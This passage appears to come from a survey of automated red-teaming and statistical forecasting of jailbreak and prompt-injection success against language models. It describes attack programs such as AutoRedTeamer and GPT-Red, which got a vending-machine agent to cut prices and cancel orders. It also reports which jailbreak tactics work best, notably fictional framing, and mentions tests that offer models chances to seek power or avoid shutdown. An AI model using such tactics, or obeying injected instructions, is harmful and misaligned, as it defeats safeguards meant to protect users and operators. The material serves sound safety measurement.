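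A full experiment took 10 to 12 hours with or without the bandit learning algorithm, because the language models do most of the computing. For Llama 3 70B, this came to 100 to 120 hours of GPU time.

The network learns from one reply per combination. Freenor and colleagues compared single replies with rates from 50 runs and found the single replies noisy, but the network can average out some of that noise over similar combinations. Some of what it learned on Mistral 7B also carried over to Llama 3 70B. Without retraining, it succeeded in 18% (high λ) and 25% (low λ) of attempts on that model, compared with 9% for random choice.

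Zymet and colleagues also report that 93% of 400 HarmBench requests succeeded against Llama 3 70B at least once in up to 150 attempts, a higher rate than for any rival program they list. The rivals' figures come from an earlier paper, and none of them is for random choice. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that sampling more replies is enough to raise this kind of success rate. A program that succeeded in 3% of attempts on every request would reach 99% after 150 attempts.

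*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a written record instead of training a network. It stores how often each attack and combination of attacks has worked, and how many model calls each attack needed. Given a new request, it looks up similar earlier requests and the attacks that worked on them. A language model then chooses the next attack, taking into account those already applied to the request. Another part of the program reads recent research papers and writes code for new attacks. It added eight attacks to the initial four, which people had designed.

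AutoRedTeamer got harmful replies from Llama 3.1 70B on 82% of 240 HarmBench requests, using about 14 model calls per request after 82 calls of preparation. PAIR succeeded on 60% with 26 calls per request, and the best single ready-made template succeeded on 63%. Unlike a fixed template, AutoRedTeamer can try something else after a refusal, so its lead over the template includes the effect of extra attempts. On GPT-4o, another learning program, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded more often than AutoRedTeamer (76% against 69%), but its preparation took 60,000 calls.

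The evidence that AutoRedTeamer's prompts are diverse is a map of prompt embeddings for three risk categories, on which they cover more area than PAIR's. There is no diversity score to compare with the other programs. Zhou, Wu and colleagues warn that the program may find weaknesses specific to one model or test set-up, and that testers who generalise from the results could get a false sense of security.

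### Training an attacker without a list of tactics

All of these programs need a list of tactics, which either a person supplies or a program extracts from earlier work. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reports that without such a list, automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that learned to attack by playing against other models. It specialises in prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in material an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. In each training scenario, GPT-Red controls one piece of that material. It earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defending models earn one for resisting the attack and finishing their task. Both sides train at the same time, so an attack stops earning rewards once the defenders learn to resist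 it, and GPT-Red has to find another.

In OpenAI's tests against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios that weren't in its training, compared with 13% for human testers. These rates depend on the number of attempts, which OpenAI's post doesn't include for either side. In ten data-theft scenarios, GPT-Red also succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 instructed to act as an attacker, and used fewer tokens.

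In a case similar to the refund assistant, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. GPT-Red got it to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

During this work, an early version of GPT-Red found a class of attack that was new to OpenAI and worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. This is some evidence that self-play can go beyond known tactics, though OpenAI gives no diversity score. The training used as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, so few other testers could repeat it.

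### Whether mixing tactics helps

A program that mixes tactics may succeed often because one tactic is strong or because it makes many attempts. In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of combining tactics. They took 12 ways of transforming a prompt, including translation, role-play and fictional framing, and applied all 132 ordered pairs to 520 harmful requests. They used the resulting prompts against three older models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model).

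A language model applied the first transformation, then applied the second to the result. A pair counted as successful if both transformations were still recognisable in enough of the final prompts and those prompts had a higher success rate than either transformation alone. Depending on the target model, 5% to 14% of the 132 pairs (about 7 to 18) met this standard, and no pair met it on all three models.

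Some pairs failed because one transformation interfered with the other. When the first altered individual characters, for example, it usually disrupted the second, and few or none of the final prompts showed both. After Bugnot and colleagues excluded the half of the pairs with the fewest intact prompts, about 10% to 28% of the remaining pairs outperformed the better of their two transformations. That is still low, because a pair exactly as effective as its better transformation would come out ahead by chance in nearly half of such comparisons. Most pairs must therefore have done worse than the better transformation alone.

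The other reason is that one transformation was much stronger than the rest. Fictional framing alone succeeded on 47% to 70% of requests, depending on the model, while the other 11 averaged 3% to 10%. Adding fictional framing to a weak transformation often raised its success rate, but the pair usually did worse than fictional framing alone. A tester who compared the pair only with the weaker transformation would wrongly conclude that mixing had helped.

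The results may be specific to rewriting a prompt in two separate steps. In the random-choice tests by Zymet and colleagues, an attacker model was given all the tactics at once, so an earlier step couldn't disrupt a later one, but three random tactics still did no better than one. Out of 10,000 attempts on Mistral 7B, 2,503 succeeded with three tactics and 2,521 with one. On Llama 3.3 70B, the numbers were 1,771 and 1,830.

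Against Llama 3.3 70B at low λ, giving the bandit three tactics per prompt instead of one reduced the number of failures it found from 5,579 to 3,711 but raised the number of distinct requests among them from 1,900 to 2,725.

Carefully chosen pairs can do much better. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) looked inside Llama 3.1 8B for pairs of framings that together weakened its tendency to refuse, and gave two promising pairs to PAIR. The final success rates were only 1.5 and 2 percentage points higher than with the stronger framing alone, because those rates were already close to 100%. Most of the benefit came in earlier turns. The first pair raised the success rate on the first turn by 28 points, and the second raised the rate on the second turn by 8 points.

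These two pairs came from a screening process, so they are weak evidence about a typical pair. Together, the experiments suggest that adding a tactic at random usually doesn't help, that a minority of combinations do, and that the useful ones differ between models. Testers therefore have to search for them on the model they are testing.

### What the search does to the sample

A search finds more failures per run by changing which prompts the testers run, so its success rate doesn't describe any fixed set of prompts. In the test of Llama 3 70B, random choice gave a rate of 8.8%, which estimates the average failure rate over the collection to within about 0.6 percentage points. The bandit gave 15.5% or 45% on the same model and collection, depending only on λ. Even the 8.8% doesn't estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, since users don't draw their messages from a list of jailbreak tactics.

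In the refund example, the failure rate was 6% for angry messages, 0.5% for the others and about 0.8% over the shop's real mail. A search that learned to send angry messages 90% of the time would produce a failure rate of 5.5%. The shop could correct this by weighting each tone's rate by that tone's share of real mail, provided the search drew its messages at random within each tone. But the programs described here also favour particular wordings, so the rate for angry messages would itself be too high, and weighting by tone couldn't fix that.

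Searching for prompts against only one model also makes comparisons between models unfair. Samvelyan and colleagues tried the prompts they had found for each model on the others. The table gives the share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe reply out of four replies.

| Prompts from a search against | Tried on Llama 2-chat 7B | Tried on Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95% | 64% |
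| Mistral 7B | 1% | 96% |

Llama 2 looks less safe than Mistral on the prompts in the first row, but almost perfectly safe on those in the second, where Mistral fails nearly every time. To compare the two models, testers need to use prompts that don't come from a search against either one, or run a separate search against each with the same budget.

The same problem appears when a developer fixes a model and tests it again. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse 1,200 of the prompts they had found, then tested it on 300 others from the same kind of search. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran a new search against the retrained model, 39% of the resulting prompts worked. The 0.3% was accurate for the old prompts, but an attacker could adapt to the retrained model. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections,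 but this figure has a similar limit because OpenAI trained the model on GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI also reports that further self-play has found new threats to existing models.

Testers can still measure how well the selected prompts work by running them again. Wu and Lim (2026) did this in *Decision Hijacking* with Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed list of actions and reports a probability for each. In 510 cases, they placed a malicious instruction in the data that Jev read, then tried up to 24 rewrites per case and kept the one that gave the attacker's action the highest probability. Averaged across cases, this highest probability rose from 4.3% to 8.4% during the search. They then ran each selected prompt five more times and counted it as a success if Jev chose the attacker's action in at least three of those runs. By that standard, the search raised the success rate from 1.8% to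 3.5%.

The fresh runs removed the effect of luck in the search, but the 3.5% success rate still depends on the mix of cases. All but one of the successes came from 42 of the 510 cases, in which either Jev had been close to choosing the attacker's action from the start or the attacker controlled most of the text. A test set with more such cases would have given a much higher rate.

Testers who want both to search for failures and to estimate the average failure rate over the collection can divide their runs. Of 10,000 runs against Llama 3 70B, they could use 2,000 for random combinations and 8,000 for the bandit at low λ. If both kept the rates that Zymet and colleagues measured, the random part would find about 176 failures and estimate the average rate to within 1.2 percentage points. The bandit would find about 3,600. The total of 3,776 is 16% lower than the 4,500 the bandit would find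 with all 10,000 runs. The testers have to report the two parts separately, because the combined rate of 38% would again depend on how they had divided the runs.

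## Predicting failures beyond the test budget

Even a test of 10,000 runs is small compared with the millions of prompts a public model answers. Researchers can't run that many, so they fit a curve to their results and extrapolate. Some forecast what share of requests will fail at least once if each is tried many more times. Others forecast the failure rate of the worst prompt in a much larger set.

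### Why the curve rises slowly

Suppose half the requests in a test fail in 10% of tries and the other half in 0.1%, where a try is one run of any variant. After N tries, the share of requests that have failed at least once is

1 − (0.9ᴺ + 0.999ᴺ)/2

The average failure rate is 5.05%. A tester who knew only the average would predict 1 − 0.9495ᴺ.

| Tries per request | Requests that have failed | Prediction from the average |
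|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | 55% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 82% | practically 100% |

After 100 tries, nearly all the easy requests have failed, but only about 10% of the hard ones have. From then on, the curve depends almost entirely on the hard half, even though that half barely affected the average.

The average is still the right figure if each try uses a new, randomly chosen request. A shop that gets 1,000 messages from different customers will then almost certainly see a failure, but someone who keeps trying to get one particular answer may not.

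With more than two levels of difficulty, the curve can keep rising slowly for a long time. If failure rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of requests that have not yet failed after N tries is 1/(N + 1), so ten times as many tries leave about a tenth as many requests. This is a power law, in which multiplying the tries by ten always divides the remaining requests by the same factor. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the remaining share shrinks like N^(−b) if the number of requests with a very low failure rate p is proportional to p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. A smaller b means that more requests have very low failure rates, so the curve rises more slowly.

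### Extending a power law

Hughes and colleagues fitted such a curve to their jailbreak results before anyone had explained it. Their formula is

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

Here ASR is the share of requests that fail on at least one of N variants, each run once, and a and b are constants for each model. When the ASR is near 100%, −log(ASR) is close to the share of requests that have not failed.

"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" reports an attack success rate (ASR) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 41% after 100 variants and 78% after 10,000. −log(ASR) therefore fell from 0.89 to 0.25, and fitting the power law −log(ASR) = aN^(−b) to these two points, where N is the number of variants, gives b = 0.28. The curve reaches 88% at 100,000 variants, which the paper did not test.

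To check the method, they fitted the curve to the first 1,000 variants and used it to predict the final ASR, after 10,000 variants for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.6 percentage points (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio). The Claude curve rises by only about 16 points between 1,000 and 10,000 variants, so an error of 4 or 5 points is a sizeable part of the change.

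The forecasts were accurate for models with a low final ASR but consistently too low for models with a high one. GPT-4o's measured curve also bent away from the power law, towards faster success. Some other curves flattened misleadingly because the search stopped once the judge labelled a reply harmful. If the researchers then read the reply and decided it was not harmful, the request counted as unbroken even though nobody had tried it further.

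### Assuming a distribution of failure rates

A tester can also estimate how failure rates vary across requests and calculate the curve from that distribution. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the rates follow a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. They choose the α and β that make the observed number of failures per request most likely. The share of requests that have not failed after N tries is then B(α, β + N)/B(α, β), where B is the Beta function. For large N, this share shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), again a power law.

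Their most accurate forecast starts from the measured ASR after n tries and uses only α:

ASR after N tries = 1 − (1 − ASR after n tries) × (n/N)^α

In one test, random changes to the text made GPT-4.1 mini fail on about 77% of requests within 100 tries. With α at about 0.33, ten times as many tries should leave 0.1^0.33, or 47%, of the remaining 23% without a failure. The forecast for 1,000 tries was therefore 89%, and the measured figure was 93%.

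The shortcut of using each request's observed rate predicts 77% for 1,000 tries as well, because it assigns zero chance of failure to any request that had no failures in the first 100. Across 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge, Feng and colleagues' forecasts from 100 to 1,000 tries were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the shortcut. Nine of their 12 forecasts were too low and two were too high.

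The forecasts can also change which attack looks stronger. Against GPT-4.1 mini, a model trained to write attack suffixes did better than random text changes on a single try. The random changes overtook it by the 15th try, and after 1,000 tries they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model.

Most prompts in real traffic are harmless. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attempt at the same harmful request, Feng and colleagues count a million prompts as 1,000 attempts.

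A Beta distribution also implies that every request fails eventually, because it gives none of them a failure rate of exactly zero. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a share of requests that never fail. *Depth, Not Breadth* adds such a share because many of its requests never failed in 100 tries, while others failed on nearly every try. But 100 tries can't identify the requests that never fail, since a request with a failure rate of 0.1% also passes all 100 tries 90% of the time. If 20% of requests haven't failed after 100 tries, the ASR after 10,000 tries could be 80% if those requests never fail, or nearly 100% if they each have a failure rate of 0.1%.

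### Whether the hardest requests run out

The curve changes shape if even the hardest request has a failure rate well above zero. In the first example, no request has a rate below 0.1%. Once the easy half has failed, each further try removes 0.1% of the remaining requests, and the decline is exponential. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, combine the two shapes in one formula for the share that has not failed:

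1 − ASR ≈ C N^(−ν) e^(−μN)

C and ν are the parameters of the power law, and e^(−μ) is the probability that the safest request produces no failure in one try. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains.

The difference matters for long forecasts. Suppose 5% of requests are unbroken after 1,000 tries. A power law with an exponent of 0.3 leaves 2.5% unbroken after 10,000. If each of those requests instead has a 0.1% chance of breaking on each try, 0.0006% are unbroken after 10,000.

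Halder and colleagues found the slower, power-law curve when they sent requests to open models without an attack. When they added text that a search program had optimised to weaken refusals, a small Llama model switched to the faster curve, but a stronger GPT model stayed close to a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues give a similar explanation for an earlier exception, Llama 3 8B. It had failed on every request within the test budget of Hughes and colleagues, so none of the requests was hard enough to slow the curve.

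### A curve that keeps getting steeper

Biroli argues that the power law itself is wrong, and proposes a model that treats variants and repeats separately. One run of a variant fails with probability

p = exp(−r − h/T)

where r is the resistance of the request whatever its wording, h is the extra resistance that a particular variant meets, and T is the temperature. If the formula gives more than 1, p is 1. Most variants of a request have a small h and a few have a large one. For a typical request to Qwen2.5-3B, one of the tested models, r is about 1.8. The most effective variants therefore fail in about 16% of runs, and the average over all variants is about 5%.

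Five numbers describe a target model under a given kind of attack: the average and spread of resistance r over requests, the average and spread of the requests' sensitivity to changes in the prompt (which determines how large h tends to be), and the correlation between resistance and sensitivity. Temperature T affects only the h term. A variant with r = 1.8 and h = 2 fails in 2.2% of runs at temperature 1 and 0.3% at temperature 0.5. When Biroli used results at temperature 1 to predict four other temperatures, the errors were about four to seven times smaller than with a formula that divided both terms by T.

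The main experiment used 400 harmful requests and two Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model answered each of a request's 100 variants 300 times, for a total of 12 million replies. The five numbers reproduced the share of requests that failed with an average error of 3.6 percentage points, for up to 100 variants and 100 runs. Fitting two numbers to every request separately, 800 in all, reduced the error only to 3.4 points.

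Biroli then ran 10,000 new variants of each request, once each, and compared the results with forecasts from the first 100. The five-number model's forecasts of the share of unbroken requests were typically off by a factor of 1.2. The Beta forecasts were off by a factor of 1.6 on the smaller language model and 1.9 on the larger.

The five-number model has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so its curve gets steeper as N grows. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the measured exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 variants to 0.63 at 300 and 0.89 at 3,000. Using ten times as many variants leaves 47% of the unbroken requests still unbroken if the exponent is 0.33, but only 13% if it is 0.89. A rising exponent would explain why the forecasts by Hughes et al. and Feng et al. were too low more often than too high.

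On the 3-billion-parameter model, though, the Beta forecast was equally good up to about 300 variants. Beyond that, the expected share of unbroken requests was below 0.1%, less than one request out of 400. Practically every request fails under both forecasts at that point, so the choice of curve hardly matters to a tester.

Biroli also argues that the size of the test set explains why the decline becomes exponential. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once the others have failed, the rest of the curve depends only on that one. In random subsets of the 400 requests, the switch came later when the subset was larger. This explains the pattern in Biroli's data, but it may not apply to Halder and colleagues' attacks, because Biroli's model excludes prompts that a program has optimised step by step.

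What these forecasts mean depends heavily on the judge. The main judge flagged 4.4% of the 3-billion-parameter model's replies, while a second judge flagged 0.3% of the same replies. In a hand check of 500 replies, 14% of the main judge's flags were correct, after weighting for how common each kind of reply was, compared with 79% of the second's. On the 20 hardest requests, which determine the end of the curve, 2 of the 97 replies flagged by the main judge alone were harmful. The five-number model predicted each judge's verdicts well, but the forecasts based on the main judge largely predict false alarms. When a reply counted as a failure only if both judges flagged it, about 10% of requests never failed in 10,000 variants.

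The evidence comes from open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, tested in English. For most of it, Biroli made the variants by adding random noise to the lists of numbers that represent a prompt's words inside the model, not by rewording the prompt. The formula also fitted the results of a smaller test with random changes to letters, but Biroli did not try paraphrases or tactics such as role-play.

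### When repeats are the cheaper choice

New variants are at least as good as repeats for finding a failure if both take the same amount of compute. Biroli's model shows how this changes when repeats take less. A language model has to process a new prompt before it can answer, but it can store that work and reuse it for further answers to the same prompt. If processing a prompt takes c times as much compute as generating one reply, N variants with M runs each take as much compute as generating N(c + M) replies.

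With a budget equal to 50 replies and c = 1, testers can run 25 variants of the typical request to the 3-billion-parameter model once each, or ten variants four times each. The first option has a 71% chance of producing a failure, and the second has an 82% chance. If processing used none of the budget, testers could run 50 variants once each, which would have a 92% chance.

| Cost of processing a new variant, in replies | Best number of runs per variant |
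|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 9.1 |

Biroli calculated these values from the fitted model and did not test them in a separate experiment. They cover only computing costs, not the work of writing variants. The gain levels off because a variant with a large h will probably keep passing however often testers repeat it.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

All the forecasts so far cover repeated tries at a fixed set of requests. A developer about to release a model may also want to know how bad the worst of the next million prompts will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a prompt's *elicitation probability*, the probability that one output sampled from the model shows a given behaviour. If the behaviour is a failure, this is the prompt's failure rate. It can be informative even when the test produces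 no failures, since a prompt with a rate of 1% is more likely to fail on a later try than one with a rate of 0.001%.

They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the highest values follow one of three general patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, in which the share of prompts scoring above ψ, written S(ψ), falls exponentially at the top end:

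log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative. Let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Then S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so −log n = aQ(n) + b, and

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, calculate Q(n) for a larger n, and convert it back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

On this line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure rate above 0.1% and one in 1,000 has a rate above 1%. As n grows from 100 to 1,000, −log p falls by one third, from 6.91 to 4.61. The forecast is that it will fall by one third again with each further tenfold increase in n.

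| One prompt in | −log p | Failure rate above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 26% |

A test of 1,000 prompts could supply the first two rows, and the rest are extrapolation.

Low failure rates add up over many prompts, so Jones and colleagues look beyond the worst prompt and also forecast the chance of at least one failure among all the prompts. They draw the prompts' failure rates partly from the test and partly from the extended line.

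The researchers tested the method on Claude models with prompts that asked for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 prompts. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. In most of these tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful reply, which is much faster than sampling.

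The Gumbel method's forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method, and low forecasts are the more dangerous kind in a safety test.

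A specific reply poorly represents all the ways a model could give harmful help. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each prompt and checked for a keyword. Their forecasts of the highest probability of the keyword appearing for any prompt were off by 17 percentage points on average, and were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed 50%.

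The method also worked on multiple-choice questions that offered the model a chance to seek power or avoid being shut down. These tests varied the developer's standing instructions, such as an instruction to act as a health assistant. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it was 14 points in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, when no instructions in the test had pushed the probability above 50%.

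### Why the line can miss

The line depends on only ten prompts, so a different sample can give a noticeably different forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, separate this noise from two other sources of error. The true scores may curve away from the line in either direction, or the test may not include a rare kind of prompt, which makes the forecast too low. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the noise usually pushes the forecast up, which fits the slight overestimates Jones and colleagues saw in some experiments.

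For the refund assistant, the missing prompts might be messages that quote a court ruling. If one customer in 10,000 sends such a message, a test of 1,000 real messages has a 10% chance of including one, while a million messages will contain about 100. If the assistant nearly always gives in to them, the scores of ordinary messages can't be used to predict these failures.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts labeled "toxic" and measured the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all 11 models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, a forecast made from 250 prompts was too low for 2,050 others by a factor of about 60. Both sets were drawn at random from the same collection, so a change in what users wrote can't explain the error.

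A better formula can't recover information missing from the test prompts, so Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned the models to keep their highest scores closer to the line. In an artificial test where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the fine-tuning typically cut it by a factor of 3.3 for one small model.

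Testers can sometimes avoid extrapolation by oversampling the prompts most likely to fail. If the shop includes court rulings 1,000 times as often as customers do, it counts each failure on those prompts as one thousandth of a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers methods for estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where ordinary sampling is impractical. The shop still has to know that court rulings are worth oversampling. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that provoking many severe failures can be dangerous even in a test.

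### The assumptions behind every forecast

All of these forecasts assume that future prompts will resemble the tested ones. Feng and colleagues warn that their α and β are specific to one set of requests, one attack, one target model and one judge, and may change if the requests change. Jones and colleagues also did not study changes in the kind of prompt, only in the number of prompts. They point out that attackers adapt to a model and users find new uses for it.

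Most checks of the forecasts can't detect this problem because they split one collection at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), for example, used 309 requests with 25 paraphrases each, and reliably forecast the highest risks in 70% of the 7,725 prompts from the other 30%. But nearly every request had paraphrases on both sides of the split, so the check only covered new wordings of familiar requests. Biroli's check was harder because it fitted the five-number model to half of the requests and predicted the other half. The predictions were good under the stricter judges, but both halves came from the same public list.

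The forecasts also assume that the pattern continues beyond the tested range. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on sets at most 1,000 times larger than the test, and Biroli's largest step was from 100 variants to 10,000. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones is a factor of a million. The target model must also stay the same, and the tries must be independent. A company breaks the first condition when it updates its filters and the second when it blocks an account after repeated refusals, though both changes work in its favor.

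A change in users' behaviour can easily outweigh the differences between the curves. Suppose one wording gets the refund assistant to promise a refund in 20% of runs, and one customer in 10,000 uses it. A million messages produce about 20 promises from that wording. If someone posts the wording on a forum and one customer in 100 copies it, a million messages produce about 2,000.

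## Results from models in public use

A released model can look almost perfectly safe in one test and fail on nearly every request in another. Much of the difference comes from what the testers counted and how many tries they allowed.

### When nearly every request fails

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) describes an automated attack on ten models, using 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The attacking program tried different lines of conversation about each behaviour and stopped once one succeeded. The attack succeeded on at least 97 of the 100 behaviours against several models, ranging in size from Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) to Kimi K2 (a trillion).

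These scores are too close to 100% to distinguish the models, which can instead be ranked by the number of queries the program sent. For each of the most vulnerable models, it needed fewer than 2,500 queries for all 100 behaviours, an average of under 25 per behaviour. It needed more for the resistant models.

Suppose one model fails 50% of the time on each request and another fails 0.5% of the time. After 1,000 tries per request, the first model has failed at least once on practically all requests and the second on 99.3%, so a score that only records whether each request ever produced a failure hardly distinguishes them. At a failure rate of p, the first failure takes 1/p tries on average, which is 2 for the first model and 200 for the second. Breaking the second model therefore takes 100 times as many tries, which gives its developer many more chances to notice.

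The average number of tries before a failure is hard to calculate when some requests never produce one. Leaving those requests out can make a safer model look weaker, because only its easier requests remain. Entering the maximum number of tries instead makes the result depend on the testers' budget. A single request can also dominate the average. If 99 requests take two tries each and the last takes 10,000, the average is about 102. Testers avoid these problems by reporting the share of requests that have produced a failure after each of several numbers of tries.

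Testers can also tell models apart by grading how bad each failure is. *AMT-X* (2026) ran 42 multi-turn attacks, covering seven categories of harm, on six models. Between 97.6% and 100% of the attacks succeeded at least partly, but only 66.7% to 78.6% produced a fully usable harmful answer. Those ranges come from three runs of the same script.

The 12-point spread in full successes is about what chance would produce. If each run has 42 independent attacks, each with a 72% chance of success, the best and worst of three runs will differ by about 12 points on average. The results for individual models are even less certain, because each model faced only seven attacks per run, so one extra success raises its rate by 14 points.

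### Success after 1, 10 and more attempts

Anthropic reports how often prompt injections, the hidden instructions that GPT-Red also specialises in, succeed after different numbers of attempts. This was unusual in spring 2026, when VentureBeat compared the major developers' safety documents. Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 4.8 included success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 had a single score, and Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

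Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 uses a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. It has 1,804 attacks that people wrote for public competitions, spread across 37 scenarios (about 49 each). The table gives the probability that an attacker gets the agent to follow a hidden instruction within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
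| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The ranking is the same in every column, but the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 grows from half a percentage point to 5.5 points. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result after 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most results were between 24% and 53%.

Some of that gap may come from the test. Gray Swan chose attacks that worked on several models. Models attacked in the competitions do worse because people tailored their attacks to them, so Anthropic left those models out of the comparison. The safeguards also differed. The Claude models ran without their special protection against injections, while the other companies' public services may have included extra protection.

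The results for Fable 5.1 are based on only five failures in 7,124 runs, a rate of 0.07%. There were about four runs per attack, so Gray Swan probably repeated the attacks. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.02% to 0.16%. However the failures are spread over the scenarios, an attacker's chance of success in 100 attempts would be at most about 7% if the failure rate is 0.07%, and at most 15% if it is 0.16%.

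In 23% of these runs, a cybersecurity or biology filter was triggered and an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead of Fable 5.1. The figures therefore describe the product that customers use, which combines two models. For Fable 5, Anthropic gives a rate of 0.6% for one attempt, but also gives 1.13% for the runs that the older model answered and 1.43% for the rest. No average of those two rates can be 0.6%. The 0.6% may be an average over scenarios, and the other two rates averages over runs.

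Results for Opus 4.5, an older model, on a Gray Swan benchmark show more clearly how the number of attempts affects how safe a model appears. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every scenario had been equally easy to attack, the 100-attempt figure would have been 99%, so some scenarios were probably much harder than others.

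Rankings can even reverse, with the agent that is safer against a single attack being much less safe against a persistent attacker. Suppose one agent always follows the hidden instruction in 5% of scenarios and never does in the rest, so its rate is 5% after any number of attempts. Another follows it 1% of the time in every scenario, so its rate is 1% after one attempt, 10% after ten and 63% after 100.

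The kind of task can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. Fable 5.1 was also most vulnerable in graphical interfaces, though less so than Opus 4.6. After 15 attempts, its attack success rate was 4.1% in graphical interfaces, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. Its overall rate of 1.0% would therefore rise if the benchmark had a larger share of scenarios with graphical interfaces.

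Anthropic built an attacker to test its Chrome extension. The attacker tries and combines many known injection techniques, which brings it closer to combinatorial red-teaming. Against Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%. Each figure comes from about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so chance could explain the fall from 8.0% to 7.6%, but probably not the fall from 13.8% to 10.8%, unless the attempts were far from independent.

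### Rates over runs, attempts and prompts

The Fable 5.1 system card also includes a test that repeats prompts without varying them. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, 61 malicious coding requests and ran each ten times. The model refused in 90.3% of the 610 runs.

As with the 12 failures in the refund test, the average doesn't show how the other 9.7% are spread across prompts. The share of prompts that fail at least once in ten runs could be about 10%, if six prompts fail every time and the rest almost never do, or about 64%, if every prompt fails equally often.

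*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) varied the wording on a much larger scale and measured the share of attempts that ended in a confirmed jailbreak. The h4rm3l family of attacks disguises the text of a request with ready-made transformations. In roughly 50,000 attempts per model, it produced 80 jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 of Fable 5 (0.04%).

A request that the testers disguised in several ways counts several times in those totals, so the 80 jailbreaks could come from 80 requests or from a handful. Still, the totals imply that if testers sent each request to Opus 4.8 in 100 randomly chosen disguises, on average at most about 16% of requests would produce a jailbreak at least once.

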